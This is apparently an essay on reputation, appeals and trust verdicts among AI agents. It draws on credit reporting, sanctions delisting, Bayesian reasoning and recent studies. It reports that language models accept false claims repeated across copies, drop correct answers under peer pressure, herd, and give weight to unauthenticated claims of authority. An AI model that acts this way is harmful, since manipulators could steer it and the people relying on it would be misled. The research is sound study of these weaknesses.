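| One-fifth weight | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Reset | 2/5 = 0.40 |

When old reports count at one-fifth weight, buyers notice the decline sooner than at full weight, but five jobs still don't erase a long record. An agent with ten good reports out of 100 would score only 0.28 after a change and five perfect jobs. The discount should apply only when the outgoing version has done some real work. Otherwise, an operator could announce trivial updates in a row until the old reports counted for almost nothing.

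Such scores are still needed alongside monitoring, which can show that the translator opened only the invoices it was supposed to, but not whether it translated the Polish well. Automatic restrictions will also sometimes stop a sound agent, which then needs a way to return, like any other agent excluded by mistake.

### Disputes and expiry in credit reporting

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, Maria Garcia can dispute a late payment that her bank recorded by mistake. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 in some cases, and must correct or delete anything it can't verify. If the bureau keeps the late payment on her report, she can add a short statement giving her side.

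The process is good at removing entries that nobody can support. It is weaker when the bank confirms an entry by checking its own faulty records. An agent registry would have a worse problem, because a rival that filed a false report will also confirm it. The registry would have to ask for evidence of the job, such as the payment and the files, and drop the report if none arrived.

Some credit repair firms commit the opposite abuse by sending bureaus large numbers of disputes about accurate entries, hoping that a lender misses the deadline. Bureaus may reject frivolous disputes, but someone has to review them first. Agents could generate such disputes almost for free, so a registry might charge a small fee and refund it if the dispute succeeds.

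The translator with 500 customers, each coming back once a year, would also lose about 41 jobs and $123 of profit over thirty days without work. A registry could limit the damage by marking the report as disputed and leaving it out of the score until the investigation ends. Dishonest agents would then dispute every report to delay the damage to their scores, so this makes more sense for a complaint about a $40 translation than for an accusation of stealing from a payroll account.

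Most negative entries must come off a credit report after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. Expiry mainly helps people whose old troubles are now weak evidence of how they will behave. It also removes errors that nobody caught, but only after years. Seven years is far too long for AI agents, since few will run the same software for even one. If the period is very short, an operator can keep several names, stop using those with bad records, and return to them once the records clear.

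### Petitions to leave a sanctions list

Getting off a sanctions list is harder, because the evidence may be secret and the body that listed a person may also decide whether to remove them. The best-known challenge came from Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a UN Security Council committee listed in October 2001 as an associate of al-Qaida. The European Union then froze his assets.

In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi because the EU had given him neither the evidence against him nor a fair chance to answer it. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months to let the EU correct this. The EU sent Kadi a summary of its reasons and kept him on its list. He sued again and won in 2010, and the EU lost its appeal in 2013. The court held that at least one of the reasons had to be both specific and backed by evidence, and that none was. By then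 the UN had removed him from its own list, 11 years after adding him.

The first *Kadi* judgment required the EU to do more than copy the UN's list, which put pressure on the UN itself. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. The process has four main steps:

1. The listed person or organisation sends a petition. It can go by email, and there are no strict rules about its form.
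2. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, which took four to six months in recent cases.
3. The Ombudsperson interviews the petitioner, if possible in person, and writes a report with a recommendation.
4. The committee decides.

The committee can overturn a recommendation under certain conditions, but according to the United Nations, it had never done so by 2024.

In *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025*, Richard Malanjum (2025), then the Ombudsperson, reported that 105 petitions had gone through the whole process by March 2025. The committee granted 72 (69 per cent) and refused 33. The granted petitions removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list. The three most recent decisions each took between 12 and 14 months. Lionel Dumont's petition, for example, reached the committee in December 2023, and the committee removed him in February 2025.

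These figures don't show that 69 per cent of the list is wrong. The test is whether there is still good reason for the listing, so somebody who did support al-Qaida can succeed by showing that they have broken with it. People with strong cases are probably also more likely to apply.

Few listed people or organisations apply. The Ombudsperson's office had accepted only 112 petitions since it began, while the United Nations (2023) counted 256 people and 89 organisations still on the list in August 2023. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, says one reason may be that listed people don't know about the process. The UN must publish a summary of its reasons and inform the relevant governments within three working days of publishing a new listing, according to the Charity & Security Network. Those governments may still not tell the person. An agent registry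 could avoid this by sending its reasons directly to the agent's operator, if it knows who that is.

The review also depends on other people's cooperation and on money. In two cases that ended in mid-2024, seven governments didn't respond to the Ombudsperson. In a later case, the UN had no funds for the trip to interview the petitioner, which delayed the report by up to two months. Slow translation delayed other reports.

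A repeat petition has to contain new information, which prevents petitioners from abusing the process by filing the same request again and again. That rule is sensible for agents too, but only if they can find out why the first appeal failed. Malanjum recommends that the committee consider updating its published reasons when it keeps somebody on the list. Otherwise, a person may have to keep answering an accusation already rejected on review.

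### Fading ratings and trial jobs

Appeals are too slow and expensive for most $40 jobs. Letting old ratings fade costs almost nothing, but it doesn't change the average rating of an agent that gets no new jobs. Suppose each report loses half its weight every 30 days, and the translator with four good reports out of six gets no new jobs. After 100 days, each report has about a tenth of its original weight, but the average is still 0.67 because the good and bad reports have faded equally.

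The fading matters once somebody gives the translator another job. A single good report now raises its score to (0.4 + 1) / (0.6 + 1), or 0.88. Without fading, it would need four good reports to get back to 0.80. Fading also helps cheats. An agent with six bad reports and no good ones would need 24 good reports to reach 0.80 without fading, but only three after 100 days of fading.

Fading therefore works best together with small *trial jobs*, which produce evidence that an excluded agent otherwise can't get. The accounting firm could pay the translator $1 to translate ten invoices, including a few for which the firm already has translations. The results may arrive within minutes, and they show how the agent performs now, whatever the reason for its bad score. However, a handful of jobs can't prove that an agent is reliable, since an unreliable one may complete them without a fault.

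Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers with low stakes is less efficient than charging them dues, because small jobs waste opportunities for both sides, while dues pass to the established players. But the players in their model differ only in whether they choose to cooperate, not in ability. A buyer also wants to know whether a translator is any good, and can find out from a trial job.

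An agent can do well on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent working at machine speed can do thousands of small jobs and build a good record in hours. A buyer can protect itself by increasing the size of jobs gradually, counting many small jobs from the same customer as one, and paying for large jobs only after checking the work. Buyers can cheat too. The accounting firm could ask 100 translators for a free sample of four different invoices each and have all 400 translated by evening. Buyers should therefore pay for trial jobs, even if the rate is low.

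### Corrections have to reach every copy

A successful appeal does little to help the translator if buyers keep using the old record. The UN deals with this by emailing changes to governments, regional organisations and private bodies. Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026) reproduces a notice about three names that the committee removed on 24 October. According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 28, 2026* (2026), such changes take effect immediately under Canadian law.

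A bank's copy of the government's sanctions list changes only when somebody updates it. Bank of America's outdated copy let some forbidden payments through. An outdated copy can also make a bank keep refusing somebody the government has already cleared, and the bank has much less reason to notice that mistake.

Under US credit law, a lender that finds it reported something false must tell every nationwide bureau it gave the information to. After a bureau deletes an entry, the consumer can have the bureau notify anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if the recipient was an employer. The bureau may restore the entry only if the lender certifies that it is accurate, and must tell the consumer within five business days of restoring it.

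Agent registries that copy from each other would need a similar rule. Suppose registry A deletes a false report that registry B has already copied. If A later imports B's data, the report returns and may look like independent confirmation. To prevent this, A has to keep a record of the deletion and the report's original number, so it can recognise the report if it returns.

Copies could also carry an expiry time. If each one lasts 24 hours, a buyer has to fetch a fresh version every day, and a deleted report disappears within a day. This works only if everyone who passes the report on keeps the original expiry time. If three registries copy it in turn and each restarts the 24 hours, the last copy can survive for three days. Buyers also need a rule for when the source is offline, since good records will expire along with the bad ones.

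Deleting the report doesn't undo decisions that others based on it. In the ring of ten agents, readmitting the first one wouldn't bring back the rest. The registry has to restore every agent that was excluded only because of the mistake, then apply the gate again. It can do this if it logged the reason for each exclusion.

Accusations in ordinary text are much harder to trace. Ash's email about Haman Harasha had no report number or expiry date, and any agent that read it might have saved a summary in its own memory. Ash could send a correction to the same mailing list, but people who got the accusation secondhand would receive the correction only if the first readers passed it on.

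## When an agent should follow the network's verdict

Until a correction has reached every copy, an agent that reads a negative verdict has to decide how much to believe it. The accounting firm's agent may have had four good jobs from a translator that the registry now marks as unfit, so its own experience conflicts with the verdict. Or it may never have dealt with the translator, in which case the verdict is its only evidence.

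### How much one flag tells a buyer

Suppose there are 2,000 translation agents, of which 5 per cent (100) are bad. A check flags 90 per cent of the bad agents and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the sound ones, so it flags 90 bad agents and 95 sound ones. The probability that a flagged agent is bad is therefore 90/185, or about 49 per cent, even though the check is right about most agents.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add evidence. The odds that an agent is bad start at 1 to 19. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is its frequency among bad agents divided by its frequency among sound ones. This ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18 for a flag and 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, for a clean result.

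| What the buyer knows | Chance that the agent is bad |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5% |
| One clean result | 0.6% |
| One flag | 49% |
| One flag and one clean result from an independent check | 9% |
| Two flags from independent checks | 94% |
| Three flags from independent checks | 99.7% |
| One flag that ten agents repeat | 49% |

When ten agents repeat a flag that came from one check, the evidence still amounts to one check. A reader who counted even three of the repeats as separate checks would be 99.7 per cent sure that the flagged agent was bad, when the evidence supports about even odds.

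The buyer can factor in its own dealings with a translator in the same way. If bad translators botch half their jobs and sound ones botch one in twenty, each good job multiplies the odds that the translator is bad by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. Four good jobs then lower the chance that it is bad from 49 to 7 per cent after one flag, but only from 94 to 57 per cent after two independent flags.

This assumes that bad translators treat the buyer no better than anyone else. A translator that does small jobs well and waits for a large prepaid order to cheat on produces the same record as a reliable one, so its good jobs have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't outweigh the flag. The accounting firm's own record is good evidence of whether a translator knows Polish, but much weaker evidence of whether it will disappear with a prepayment.

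### When a follower's agreement counts

Philosophers have debated the same problem in people, such as whether a novice should believe five experts over two who disagree with them. Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that numbers alone don't settle it, because a guru's disciples add no support to the guru's claim if they would repeat it whether it was true or false.

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that it is hard even to say which kind of dependence is supposed to make an extra opinion worthless.

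Likelihood ratios resolve much of this. Suppose agent A flags a translator and agent B repeats the flag. If B repeats everything A posts, B is equally likely to agree whether the translator is bad or sound, so the ratio is 1 and the chance that the translator is bad stays at 49 per cent. But suppose B first looks at the disputed files, then repeats all of A's correct flags and only half of its mistaken ones. The ratio is then 2, and the chance rises to 65 per cent. B's agreement is now evidence, even though B wouldn't have looked at the files without A's flag. Goldman is therefore right that mere repetition adds no evidence, but his critics are right that some followers do more than repeat.

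Zach Barnett's *Belief dependence* (2019) proposes a test based on prediction. If one could be certain in advance that two thinkers, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of them holding it. An agent could apply this to a registry by checking how often a group of reporters has disagreed in the past. If five of them gave identical verdicts on the last 200 translators, it should count them as one. (Five flawless checkers would also always agree, but then one would be enough.)

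Most real cases lie between a pure copy and a separate observation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for reports whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance. If any two errors have correlation ρ, then *k* reports are worth this many independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than two.

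To use the formula, an agent has to know the correlation, which it generally can't work out from the reports themselves. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that identical sets of reports can come from one source or from many and can call for different conclusions. In the paper's experiment, a language-model agent extracted estimates from invented documents in more than 20,000 calls. A method that treated the reports as independent gave a range that contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report. With 32 reports on the same document, the range became far too narrow and contained the true value 26 per cent of the time.

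Filtering out similar reports didn't solve the problem. Bara tested a filter that groups reports by similarity. It was very sensitive to changes in wording but barely responded to a fourfold change in the true number of sources.

### What a mistake costs

The buyer's decision should depend on the stakes as well as the probability that the agent is bad. Suppose a good translation is worth $4 more to the accounting firm than it costs, and a bad one loses the firm $40. Under the bank's rule for refusing payments, the firm should refuse when the chance of a bad agent exceeds 4/(4 + 40), or about 9 per cent. One flag puts that chance at 49 per cent, so the firm should refuse.

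Every other firm with the same stakes should refuse too. All 185 flagged translators then lose their customers, including the 95 sound ones, even though no buyer reasoned badly. A second independent check would clear about 90 of those 95, along with 9 of the 90 bad agents. But a buyer that dealt with the cleared translators would only about break even, so it has little reason to pay for the check. It has no reason to pay if an unflagged translator offers the same work at the same price.

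The 9 per cent threshold also assumes a single job. Suppose the firm expects to place 50 orders, can't find an equally good supplier, and would leave after the first bad job. If a bad translator cheats on the first job, the firm risks $40 to gain $200, so the translator is worth trying if the chance that it is bad is below 83 per cent. The same flag should then deter a one-off buyer but not a regular one. The threshold would stay very low for a payroll agent, whose first bad job could cost a month's wages.

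### How a few early choices can mislead everyone

Buyers often see what others decided but not why. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can lead a whole group of sensible people to the wrong choice, through what economists call an *information cascade*.

Suppose a new translator is equally likely to be sound or bad. Buyers decide one after another whether to hire it. Each runs a private test that is right 70 per cent of the time and can see earlier buyers' choices but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a buyer goes by its own test. The translator is in fact sound, but this happens:

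1. The first buyer gets a bad test result by chance and refuses.
2. The second buyer also gets a bad result and refuses.
3. The third buyer gets a good result. It can infer that the first two had bad ones, which outweigh its own, so it refuses.
4. The fourth buyer realises that the third would have refused whatever its test had shown. It therefore learns nothing from the third refusal, has the same evidence as the third buyer had, and refuses as well.

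Every later buyer is in the same position, so a hundred refusals can be based on just two unlucky tests. With these numbers, a sound translator ends up in a cascade of refusals about 16 per cent of the time. If 100 buyers pooled their test results and went by the majority, they would almost never reject it.

According to *Steering the Herd* (2025), a cascade starts when the public estimate that the translator is sound leaves the range between 1 − *q* and *q*, where *q* is the probability that a buyer's test is right. Outside that range, buyers' choices no longer reveal their test results. If tests are right 70 per cent of the time, two refusals lower the estimate to 16 per cent, below the 30 per cent needed for a good result to change a buyer's mind. But if the next buyer's test is right 90 per cent of the time, a good result raises its estimate to 62 per cent, so it should hire the translator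 however many others have refused.

A registry can prevent this kind of cascade by publishing what buyers observed instead of only whom they refused. Publishing observations matters most for refusals, which the hot stove effect makes hard to correct.

### When a network learns the truth

Agents may also exchange opinions many times before they act. In the DeGroot model, each agent starts with an estimate of, say, a translator's error rate, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of agents it listens to. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through other agents, and opinions don't cycle forever, all the agents settle on one value.

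That value is a weighted average of the starting estimates. An agent's weight in it, called its *influence*, depends on how much other agents listen to it and how influential those agents are. Basic EigenTrust solves the same equation for its scores.

Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that the shared value approaches the truth as such a network grows, provided that even the most influential agent's influence shrinks towards zero. This assumes that the starting estimates are independent and right on average.

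Suppose every buyer gives half its weight to one rating service and divides the rest among the other buyers, while the service divides all its weight equally among the buyers. The service then has a third of the total influence, whether there are 100 buyers or a million. If its first estimate of the error rate was 30 points too high, the buyers will agree on a figure about 10 points too high. Adding more buyers doesn't reduce this error, but it makes the agreement look more convincing.

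### Defer, judge alone or combine the two

The best argument for full deference is that some agents cheat each partner once, and buyers who rely on their own experience discover such an agent only after it cheats them. Deference also keeps punishment strong. In the earlier example, a cheat that loses 500 yearly customers loses $1,500 in profit, but only $1,200 if 100 of them keep buying because it has always treated them well.

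But if every agent follows the network's verdict, none will try the rejected agents, and there will be no new evidence about them. The verdict is useful partly because some agents still check for themselves.

An agent that judges partners only from its own experience is immune to slander and false praise. It can also account for how a partner treats it in particular, but it knows nothing about strangers.

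Kamvar and colleagues suggested a mixture for EigenTrust:

*t*ₚₑᵣₛₒₙₐₗ = *d* × *t* + (1 − *d*) × *c*

Here *t* is the list of global scores, *c* is the peer's own normalised ratings, and *d* is a number between 0 and 1. The purpose is to let a peer avoid another peer that has served it badly, even if that peer serves the rest of the network well.

The formula does this only in part, because a zero in *c* can mean either bad experience or none. In the four-agent example, A had mostly bad dealings with N, whose global score was 0.067. With *d* at 0.5, A's personal score for N is 0.034. A stranger with the same global score would also get 0.034, so A would be equally likely to choose either. A fixed *d* also gives a buyer's experience with a partner the same weight after one dealing as after a hundred.

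It would make more sense for the buyer's own record to count for more as it grows. Jøsang's subjective logic can do this if the network's score serves as the base rate. In a slightly more general form, with *r* good and *s* bad dealings of the buyer's own and a network score of *a*, the combined score is:

(*r* + *K* × *a*) / (*r* + *s* + *K*)

The buyer gives the network's score the same weight as *K* dealings of its own. Suppose the network gives a translator 0.90 and *K* is 10. A buyer with no experience of the translator uses 0.90. If two of the first ten jobs turn out well, the buyer's score for the translator falls to 0.55, and after 20 good jobs out of 100 it is 0.26. The buyer therefore relies less on the network as it gains experience. *K* should reflect independent dealings, so fifty reports from one operator's fake customers should count as one dealing at most.

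An average score doesn't show how serious a failure was. An agent should stop dealing with any agent proven to have stolen from a payroll account, even once, whatever its combined score.

### Orders from people with authority

The verdicts discussed so far are evidence, which an agent may outweigh with better evidence. A court order, a sanctions listing or an instruction from the agent's own operator binds the agent even if it has evidence that the decision is wrong. The accounting agent may not pay a supplier on a sanctions list, even if it is 95 per cent sure that the supplier is innocent. The law binds its operator either way, and asset freezes would achieve little if every payer could make its own exceptions.

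An agent should obey such decisions partly because identifiable people answer for them and others can challenge them. If the agent thinks a listing is a mistake, it should tell its operator, who can take the matter up with the authority. The agent has no such reason to obey a vote of 10,000 agents, however lopsided. An operator can still order its agent never to deal with anyone who scores below 0.8, in which case the agent follows the network because somebody accountable told it to.

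Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic and from the businesses and users it works for, but treats instructions from other agents as information to consider. The constitution also tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight.

The agent has to be sure that an order is genuine, and language models aren't naturally careful about this. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing in the text authenticates it. Anyone who can write the text can therefore give it more weight by naming an authoritative source. An agent should look up a supposed sanctions listing on the government's own site before acting on it.

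### How language models count copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models mistake repetition for confirmation. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, backed by one news report or by three identical reprints from different outlets. Sometimes a note explained that all the reprints came from one wire story. These are the shares of false claims the models accepted:

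| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used the note, and even then the note had less effect when the reports were reworded. The model accepted all the claims when three reports used different words, and still accepted 36 per cent when a note said that the reports were rewrites of one story.

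Newer models can do the arithmetic of combining reports almost perfectly if they have the necessary facts. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources, along with the reports' reliability and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly all of 2,976 problems. But Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of one report as 2.9 independent reports.

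Telling the models to count each source only once made the two strongest less accurate whenever the extra reports contained some new information. It helped Haiku when the reports were copies or near-copies. In a smaller test that described the dependence between reports only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. Both matched it in all 998 when they had the figures. A registry that published where each report came from would therefore help strong models more than a general warning about duplicates.

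### How language models respond to a majority

An agent may give up a correct judgment simply because others disagree. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured this in 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question alone and then saw answers attributed to other models. The table shows how often it dropped a correct answer for the wrong one its peers gave:

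| Peers' answers | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong peer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| A wrong majority with one correct dissenter | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Four wrong peers, all in agreement | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to abandon. But a model facing four wrong peers gave up 15 per cent even of the general-knowledge answers it had kept against one.

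Telling models to stand firm can also make them less likely to accept correct answers from their peers. The strongest earlier remedy raised the share of correct general-knowledge answers that models kept by 8 percentage points, but lowered the share of correct peer answers they adopted after a mistake by 15 points. Only having the model reason step by step before answering improved both measures, and it worked only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the model could derive the answer. For a trust decision, this suggests that giving the agent something to check, such as invoices with known translations, is better than telling it to distrust the other agents.

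Models also follow peers more often when they share a group label, even a meaningless one. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models against seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models followed their peers 13 per cent of the time. When everyone was assigned to a "blue" or "green" group, the models followed peers of their own colour 16 per cent of the time and peers of the other colour 4 per cent of the time. Having the models reason before answering halved the 13 per cent figure and removed most of the group effects. An agent that doesn't reason first might trust a colluder more for claiming to belong to its group.

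In these two experiments the peers' answers came from a script. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, instead studied crowds formed by the agents' own choices. They ran 168,480 agents on 13 models. Each agent chose from 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics of four and decided which to recommend. In some groups the agents could see how many recommendations each song already had.

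Those counts pulled the agents away from the choices they made alone. The average shift was several times as large as in an earlier experiment with people. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back towards the songs people liked when choosing alone. The models did not consistently recover in this way. More capable models herded less, but they didn't always recover. The comparison with people is rough because they heard the songs, while the models only read the lyrics.

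*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that some reported herding may come from how researchers set up their tests. It argues that when a prompt lists how many peers chose each answer, advanced models recognise a classic psychology experiment and behave accordingly. When agents talked around a table instead, an effect reported in earlier work shrank, and in some set-ups vanished. This objection is weaker for trust scores, because an agent that consults a registry does read a ready-made number.

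Having a second agent review the verdict may not help either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed of information accepted rumours more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

### Knowing whom to distrust is only half the job

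Unlike these experiments, *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to judge possible partners. Five agents negotiated over a series of 20 projects, and each deal needed four of their five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the others updated their private trust scores for every other agent, and there was no shared registry.

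The honest agents usually identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone didn't produce more deals. In games with one tough bargainer and three more flexible honest agents, those running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal this often:

| What the agents received | Games that ended in a deal |
| --- | --- |
| No trust scores | 46% |
| Trust scores without instructions | 36–45% |
| Trust scores with instructions on how to use them | 58–69% |
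| The same instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49% |
| The same instructions, with random scores | 56% |

The ranges cover three methods of calculating trust. Fixed and random scores gave no clear improvement over having no scores, so the agents needed both accurate scores and guidance. Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at identifying the saboteur but benefited less from identifying it.

Distrust itself caused some of the failures. Honest agents voted against acceptable deals because they expected the saboteur to block them, although the four honest votes would have been enough. A buyer's agent could make a similar mistake by refusing a reliable translator because it expects everyone else to refuse. Operators should therefore tell their agents how to respond to a low score, such as by requiring a sample or limiting prepayment, instead of supplying only the number.

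### What to ask about a verdict

An agent that meets a bad verdict can ask a few questions before it acts. Suppose again that one flag has raised the chance that a translator is bad from 5 to 49 per cent, and that the agent should refuse above 9 per cent:

- Who made the report, and did they deal with the translator? If the flag came from a rival that flags 40 per cent of sound competitors, the chance is only 11 per cent.
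- How many separate observations lie behind it? Two make it 94 per cent, but copies leave it at 49.
- How old is it? If there is a 30 per cent chance that the operator has since replaced the software with something of ordinary quality, the figure falls to 36 per cent.
- Which task does it concern? A complaint about slow delivery says little about accuracy, so for a job with no deadline the chance may still be close to 5 per cent.
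- What would a small test cost? This matters most when the other answers are missing.

Suppose 95 per cent of bad translators fail a sample job and 95 per cent of sound ones pass it. A pass lowers the chance that the translator is bad from 49 to 5 per cent, which is low enough for the firm to hire it. If the firm gains $4 from a good job and loses $40 on a bad one, testing first is worth about 98 cents on a single order, so a $1 sample isn't quite worth buying. If the firm expects to place a second order and would leave after a bad first job, the same sample is worth almost $3.
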